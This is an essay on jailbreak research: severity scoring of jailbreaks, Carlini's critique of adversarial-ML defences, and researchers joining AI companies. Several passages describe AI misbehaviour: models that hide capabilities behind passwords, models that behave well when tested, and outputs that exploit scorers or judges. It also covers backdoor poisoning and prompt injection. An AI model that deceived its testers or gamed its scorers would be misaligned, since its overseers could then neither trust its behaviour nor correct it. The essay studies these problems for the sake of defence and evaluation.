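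A gain score also depends on how thoroughly someone has explored the jailbreak. A reporter who demonstrates it only on easy tasks will show little gain, even if it would also work on hard ones. Companies could reduce this problem by testing a reported technique on tasks that only their strongest model can do. Raters also have to consider output quality. Under Anthropic's rules, a technique that mixes correct results with many false ones scores lower if an expert has to sort them, so the rating includes a form of the jailbreak tax.

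Adding the scores has weaknesses that critics of CVSS have pointed out for years. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that CVSS turns ordered categories into numbers and combines them with a formula that nobody has properly justified. Adding the scores counts a step from 0 to 1 for discovery the same as a step from 2 to 3 for gain, though the two may not increase the danger equally. In the hypothetical example, if the public trick gave even a slight advantage over free models, its total would rise to 7 and it would rank above the experts' jailbreak, at 6, unless the floor for capability gain corrected the order.

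*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 by how many vendors and models it affects, how many subjects it can be adapted to, and how closely the output matches what the attacker wanted (fidelity). A technique that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. Anyone with access to the models can measure most of this. But the score doesn't include capability gain, so a jailbreak that extracts facts from a public encyclopedia could score highly.

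Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposals with CVSS and two newer systems for software flaws, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS uses past data to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days. SSVC replaces the score with a series of questions that lead to a decision, such as whether to repair a flaw immediately or at the next regular update. SSVC may suit a government better, since a government has to decide whether to act and a score does not settle that decision. An EPSS for jailbreaks would need records of how often attackers use particular techniques, and most of those records are in the logs of the companies that run the models.

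The Frontier Model Forum is taking comments on its framework until 21 December 2026, and advises against relying on it before then.

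## A warning to alignment researchers, and the move into AI companies

Nobody has a formula for whether an answer is harmful, so researchers and companies still argue about how to score jailbreaks. In July 2024 Carlini warned alignment researchers that the lack of such a formula would make their problem harder than the one his own field had failed to solve. He spoke in Vienna, just before that year's ICML conference, at a workshop with 129 participants, according to the organisers' summary, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). He introduced himself as a computer security person who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone else in the room.

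### Nine thousand papers

Carlini began his talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, with a picture of a tabby cat that a classifier recognised with 88% confidence. After a change too small for a person to notice, the classifier labelled the picture "guacamole" with 99% confidence. He said that nobody has a reason to make a classifier mistake cats for guacamole, but that the error pointed to a weakness in all machine-learning models. By his count, researchers had written over nine thousand papers on the problem in ten years and made very little progress.

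He was puzzled that researchers kept publishing defences that did not work, because defences for image classifiers should be easy to test. People have to find the bugs in an ordinary compiled program one by one, but a tester can find a classifier's mistakes automatically by following the gradient.

Carlini demonstrated this on a defence that had just appeared at IEEE S&P, one of the leading computer-security conferences. The developers' own code trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy. When he ran their attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%. The attack should have lowered accuracy, so Carlini reversed its direction by replacing the plus sign in front of the step in the projected gradient descent formula with a minus sign. Accuracy then fell to 5%.

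The defence was called Sabre, and Carlini had described its problems two months earlier in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). The original evaluation showed clear signs of gradient masking, caused by a bug in the code. Correcting one line reduced accuracy under attack to 0%. Sabre's developers responded by changing the defence and adding a component their paper had not described, but the new code also had a bug. The minus sign broke the fourth version they released.

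Carlini chose Sabre as an example because it was easy to break. He expected the audience to object that a field should be judged by its best work, so he also showed the record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, the record had been rising roughly in a straight line. That trend would have taken it to about 90% by 2024, but it levelled off. A stronger test than AutoAttack could only lower these scores, so the true accuracy may be worse. Carlini suggested that the field might have chosen too hard a problem, since attackers could see the whole model and change any pixel, though he pointed out that any five-year-old can do the underlying task of telling objects apart, such as a cat and guacamole.

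The research had also changed little in practice. In a February 2024 lecture, *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, Carlini said that the developers of the largest models did not use adversarial training, differential privacy or defences against model stealing, and did not filter poisoned examples out of their training data. He blamed this largely on attacks that worked mainly in academic settings. Ten days later, OpenAI restricted its interface because of the model-extraction attack that he and his colleagues had disclosed to it. This one attack on a commercial system had led a company to act within about three months, which years of work on image defences had not done.

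### Why alignment looked harder

An image classifier's goal is simply to give the correct label. Carlini asked how anyone would write a function for a language model that equals 1 when the model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even that function would not be enough, because an automated attack needs a score that improves gradually as the attack gets closer to success. Researchers instead use the probability that the model's reply opens agreeably, but even if no prompt produces that opening, some prompt might still get the harmful answer in a different form.

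Carlini therefore expected researchers to publish claims of robustness that they could not define, and to test them by having people try their best to break them. At the same workshop, Stuart Russell of Berkeley called for AI systems with formal guarantees of safety rather than safety measures added afterwards. His proposal has the same problem, because nobody can prove that a system has a property without first defining it exactly.

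Gleave, of FAR.AI, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, because a picture can have a million values that an attacker can adjust continuously, whereas a prompt might have a thousand words, each from a list of about 100,000 tokens. But he worried that nobody would know when a defence had succeeded. He said he could judge an image defence in two days, and he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later showed that twelve published defences failed, but they still had no test that would show that a defence worked.

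Carlini's main advice was to avoid any problem that contains the adversarial-example problem, because otherwise "you're going to lose". CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that he later helped build, fits this advice because it does not require the language model to be impossible to fool.

### The worst-case argument

Carlini gave alignment researchers a reason to care about attacks, though few of them worry mainly about people who type strange suffixes into a chatbot. He said that someone who tries to cause a failure provides a good estimate of the worst that can happen, and that "if randomness alone could make it work, the adversary would have succeeded". He applied this to the fear that a model might happen to discover how to deceive its user, arguing that this won't happen by accident if a person trying to cause it can't.

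Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The adversary can try every input that could arise by chance.
2. If one of these inputs causes the failure, the adversary will find it.
3. Therefore, if the adversary finds no failure, chance will not produce one.

In symbols, let $F$ be the set of inputs that cause the failure, $A$ the set that the adversary can try, and $D$ the distribution of inputs in ordinary use. The second premise means that an unsuccessful adversary has shown $F \cap A = \emptyset$. The first means that every input with a positive probability under $D$ is in $A$. It follows that

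$$P_{x \sim D}(x \in F) = 0$$

The logic is valid, so the argument depends on whether real tests satisfy the premises.

Most tests cover only some of the relevant inputs. Participants in Anthropic's bounties tried to get answers to eight or ten questions about weapons. If every participant fails, researchers learn little about whether an AI agent might delete a user's files halfway through a long task, because nobody looked for that failure or gave the agent such a task.

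The premise that an adversary will find any failure that exists is even weaker. The text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried in 2023 missed most of the solutions known to exist. Random testing usually misses rare failures too, yet a model that fails on one input in a million will fail about 1,000 times in a billion requests. A skilled adversary should do much better than random testing, but only if gradients or experience guide the search towards the failures.

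A failure that an adversary can cause may still be practically impossible by chance, and Carlini did not claim otherwise. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even if a trillion of them broke a model, a random suffix would work with a probability of only about $10^{-78}$. A GCG suffix is therefore almost no evidence that the model will misbehave in ordinary use. Jailbreaks in plain language are more worrying in this respect, because a user could make a similar request by accident.

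The argument is weakest in the case that most concerns alignment researchers, where the model itself works towards the failure. Inputs that arise by chance are not chosen for their results, but a model that had learned a harmful goal would choose its actions to achieve it, and during a long task it would write much of the text that it later reads. If it searches better than the testers, it could reach a failure that they missed. It might also behave well whenever it detects a test. Two other speakers in Vienna touched on this possibility. Neel Nanda warned of systems that appear aligned but hide dangerous behaviour, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov showed that fine-tuning can unlock abilities that a model hides unless given a password.

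Krasheninnikov's result suggests that the argument would be stronger if testers could change the model's weights, because they might then not need a password that they may never guess by typing prompts. Ruling out failures that the model itself seeks would require an adversary who is at least as capable as the model and controls everything it can observe, and no bug bounty comes close to meeting that standard.

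### How attacks bear on alignment

Some alignment researchers had taken adversarial attacks seriously before Carlini's talk. In 2018 Paul Christiano, whose work on human preferences led to refusal training, wrote a paper with Carlini, Goodfellow and others on adversarial examples that are not limited to small changes. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) described every contemporary machine-learning system as vulnerable and called this a serious problem for existing alignment proposals.

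Training can create an adversary even when nobody wants to break anything. Many alignment proposals use one model to check or score another. When a developer trains a model to get high scores, the training favors any output that scores well, including outputs that the scorer rates highly by mistake. Similarly, researchers who use an automatic judge to search for jailbreaks can end up with prompts that exploit the judge's errors. A scorer therefore has to withstand optimization by the model it supervises, which is the problem that defenders of image classifiers failed to solve. This connection to alignment is stronger than the argument from chance failures, because it doesn't assume that accidents resemble attacks.

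Some researchers who work in both fields also see a similar pattern of research in them. In *Powering Up Capability Evaluations* (2024), Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who studies adversarial training for AI safety, described a decade-long game of cat and mouse in which researchers kept introducing defences and others quickly broke them.

### From "harder" to "not making any progress"

Carlini developed his warning further with three researchers at ETH Zurich in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They argued that the move to language models had made the field's problems less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate, and cautioned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress. The version for ICML 2026 has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

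They compared six areas of research with their older counterparts. One is poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. The attacker may do this to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that later makes the model misbehave.

| Area | The older problem | The problem with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Cause a wrong label with a small change to a picture | Cause "harmful" text, which has no formal definition, with any input |
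| Models that resist fine-tuning | The attacker changes only the input | The attacker also changes the weights |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Link a trigger to a wrong label in one round of training | Link it to a vaguely defined behaviour that later training may remove |
| Prompt injection | Small changes to one input | Any text, possibly over many steps and tool calls |
| Membership inference | Separate a known training set from similar data | Separate examples in a secret dataset full of near-copies |
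| Unlearning | Remove the influence of one example | Remove a whole subject but keep related knowledge |

Unlearning, or removing the influence of particular training data, was a precise problem for small classifiers but became vague for large models. Exact solutions exist for small classifiers because a developer can arrange the training so that retraining without the unwanted example is affordable. No such standard exists for removing "dangerous biology" from a large model. The knowledge is spread over countless documents, some of it is also ordinary biology, and retraining without those documents is very expensive. Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, has a similar problem. A model may be able to describe the plot of *Harry Potter* after training only on reviews and fan discussions, so it is unclear whether that ability shows the book was in the training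 data.

Poisoning was the only area in which Rando and colleagues found every difficulty on their list. Researchers would ideally train a model with and without the poisoned data and compare the two, but a single training run can cost millions of dollars. With prompt injection, success can be easy to define, for instance as an e-mail sent to the attacker. But few open models were good enough at using tools, so researchers had to test closed systems that companies change without notice.

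Automatic judges can make an evaluation circular. A developer could build a defence that blocks every answer a language-model judge labels harmful. If researchers then evaluate the defence with the same judge, the defence will get a perfect score, however many harmful answers the judge misses. And if an attack causes the model to give a harmful answer and the judge to label it harmless, the test records a successful attack as a failure.

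### Four objections

One of the four opposing views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the problems have become harder only because researchers finally study real threats. On this view, bounded changes to pictures were always a simplification, and the field could have invented similar ones for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. This explains the slowdown in progress but doesn't disprove it. Rando and colleagues also treat the choice of real problems as a possible reason for the difficulty, and they recommend, among other things, going back to simpler problems.

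Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should never explain how to make explosives, whatever the context, while an image classifier must still label real guacamole as guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions, so a developer who wants to block every route would have to refuse those questions too. They compare defences that look for harmful internal representations, such as circuit breakers, with the detectors of 2017, which also seemed to recognise attacks until someone designed new ones to evade them.

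Supporters of layered commercial defences argue that making failure less likely may be enough. Rando and colleagues accept that these defences protect users, but object that keeping them secret prevents rigorous testing.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues answer that average behaviour may have improved while worst-case security has barely changed, since attackers can still get harmful answers from most models. This distinction omits how much effort a determined attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak a newer model, and defenders can make real progress on that measure without making attacks impossible. The 2026 title is defensible if progress means a reliable defence against an attacker with unlimited resources, but it is too strong if progress includes making attacks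 more difficult.

### Better questions

Rando and colleagues suggest that every paper should state whether it studies a real security problem or tries to improve scientific understanding. Researchers don't need an exact definition of harm to show that a deployed product can cause obvious harm, but those who want to understand robustness should choose a small, formal problem on which others can measure progress. In 2025, Schwinn, who had re-tested circuit breakers, and others similarly called for simpler objectives that researchers can measure and reproduce.

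The history that Carlini told in Vienna gives reason to doubt this advice, because thousands of papers failed to solve the small, formal problem of defending against bounded changes to CIFAR-10 pictures. Rando and colleagues concede this, but reply that researchers who can't solve a well-defined problem have little hope of solving a vague one. Failure is also easier to see on a formal problem. Everyone could see the best CIFAR-10 results level off, whereas jailbreak success rates from different papers can't be plotted on one curve.

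Rando criticised attack research more directly in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a post in the ICLR conference's blog track. He compared jailbreak research to the competition for slightly higher scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The first jailbreaks had shown that refusal training was fragile, and GCG and automated jailbreaks had shown new ways to exploit that weakness. He thought many later papers only reported that a variation on a known trick worked a few percentage points more often.

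Rando saw a better model in computer security. A buffer overflow is a bug that lets an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it and so take control of a program. After a famous article explained how to exploit such bugs, the influential work found different ways to exploit them or built protections into compilers and operating systems. Researchers did not write hundreds of papers on minor variations. Similarly, Rando wanted jailbreak papers to break a defence that its developers claimed was robust, find a new kind of weakness, or study a new setting such as AI agents. He advised against inventing another fictional scenario or encoding, and against showing that a small change gets around a patch, since everyone already knows that patches don't remove the underlying weakness.

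Rando argued that small improvements to attacks achieve little, noting that researchers still tested robustness with the original GCG rather than its successors. But relying on GCG can make models look more robust than they are, since it rarely worked against the defended models that Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues broke with a newer attack. That attack was more than a variation on GCG, so it might pass Rando's test for a worthwhile paper, but its success shows that better attacks can be useful even when they reveal no new kind of weakness.

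Rando's post included other objections from colleagues. They argued that authors are poor judges of their own work's importance, and that routine papers bring people into the field who may later do something better. He largely agreed about the newcomers but wanted them to work on more promising problems. He regarded safety and security as very different goals, and thought work on jailbreaks was unlikely to bring meaningful progress on either. The larger problem, in his view, was that nobody knows how to make language models reliably behave as intended. He suggested that researchers look instead at a long agenda of open problems in alignment and safety, which he had helped write.

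### Who moved, and why

By 2026 several of these researchers had joined the companies whose models they used to attack. Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. Milad Nasr led the extraction of ChatGPT's training data while at Google DeepMind, and was at OpenAI by the time of the study of twelve defences. Rando wrote the 2025 position paper at ETH Zurich, and the 2026 version lists him at Anthropic. Tramèr and Zhang stayed in Zurich.

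Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and one of the researchers behind GCG, co-founded Gray Swan. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and later became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety decisions.

Carlini explained his move in *Career Update* (2025), a shortened version of a document he had sent to colleagues. He had joined Google Brain in 2018, after his doctorate, and called it a dream job. Google later merged Brain into DeepMind, whose leadership, he wrote, no longer supported the kind of security research he wanted to do. He believed that research on flaws in machine learning should be public by default, and that papers should be written for scientists, without promotional language or legal hedging. He said that approval to publish had become much harder to get, and that he had managed it only by pushing ahead regardless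 of the rules. He kept the details of his complaints private.

He considered starting a non-profit, for which he had potential funders, and briefly considered a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of advanced models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at supervising others. A company job was easy to leave, whereas a non-profit or university would require him to commit for two or three years. Before deciding, he spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from founders to junior researchers. They told him that the company treats safety as research to be shared rather than as a competitive advantage.

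Carlini did not fully trust Anthropic and advised others never to fully trust any company. He committed to only one year there. In April 2026, after that year had ended, a listing for his talk *Black-Hat LLMs* (2026) still named Anthropic as his employer.

### Changing views of AI risk

In the same post, Carlini wrote that he did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, though he was very uncertain, and that he would reconsider working at such a company if it began to look possible. He did not cite an imminent catastrophe as a reason for his move.

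His opinion of language models had nevertheless changed a great deal. He wrote in March 2025 that for years he had regarded them as fun toys with no practical use. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), from the same month, he said it wouldn't surprise him if models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they merely became somewhat better and cheaper.

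By October 2025 Carlini was asking an audience of language-model researchers whether they should be building these systems at all. The written version of the talk, *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), says that the models already harm people and may bring serious further risks. In a passage that the blog hpc.social quotes, Carlini answers people who find the larger risks fanciful. He points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, justifies the technology with equally extreme benefits, such as eliminating most cancers and doubling the human lifespan. Carlini argues that anyone who thinks models could become powerful enough to do that should also consider what else they could do.

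This is an argument about consistency. It works against people who promise enormous benefits and dismiss enormous risks, but not against someone who expects only modest effects of either kind. It also doesn't show how likely the risks are.

His work also changed. For most of his career he had studied what attackers could do to models, but *Nicholas Carlini*, a profile by the training programme MATS, says he studies "what bad things you could do with, or do to, language models". According to JBizNews' *The Skeptic Anthropic Hired to Break Its AI Now Helps Calm Washington*, he said in a 2026 talk that an Anthropic model had helped him find serious flaws in Linux and in a web-publishing program, something he had not managed before in either. The article says he reportedly sent colleagues a note two days later urging Anthropic not to release the model. If that is correct, his main concern had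 become what a model could help an attacker do to other people's software.

### Access and independence

Researchers inside a company can examine a model before its release, see its weights and persuade colleagues to change it. Nasr and Carlini, who studied ChatGPT from outside OpenAI, could only recommend that the company test base models, which an employee could do directly.

Researchers have kept working together across companies despite these moves. The study of twelve defences had authors from three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Friendships and shared methods from the earlier period probably made this easier. However, none of the twelve defences came from OpenAI or Anthropic. The team broke OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini but did not test the filters that either company relies on to block dangerous requests. This does not prove bias, since most of the targets were published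 defences that anyone could examine. But outsiders still had to supply the independent evidence about those filters, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it broke both companies' systems.

Publication depends on the employer's goodwill. Carlini's experience at Google shows that this goodwill can change when a company reorganises or its leaders set different priorities. He also admitted that Anthropic had given him special treatment and he didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances. The position paper is a small sign that Anthropic has honoured them, because two of its employees put their names to the claim that the field is making no progress while the company was reporting successes with its classifiers. But readers see only the papers a company allows, so they can't tell what it has held back.

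An employee's expertise can also serve the company's interests. In June 2026, during the dispute over Fable and Mythos, Willison noted a report that Carlini was one of three Anthropic staff meeting the US Commerce Department. Carlini was well qualified to explain what a jailbreak did and did not prove. But Anthropic wanted the government to restore access to its models, so officials had reason to compare his account with one from someone outside the company.
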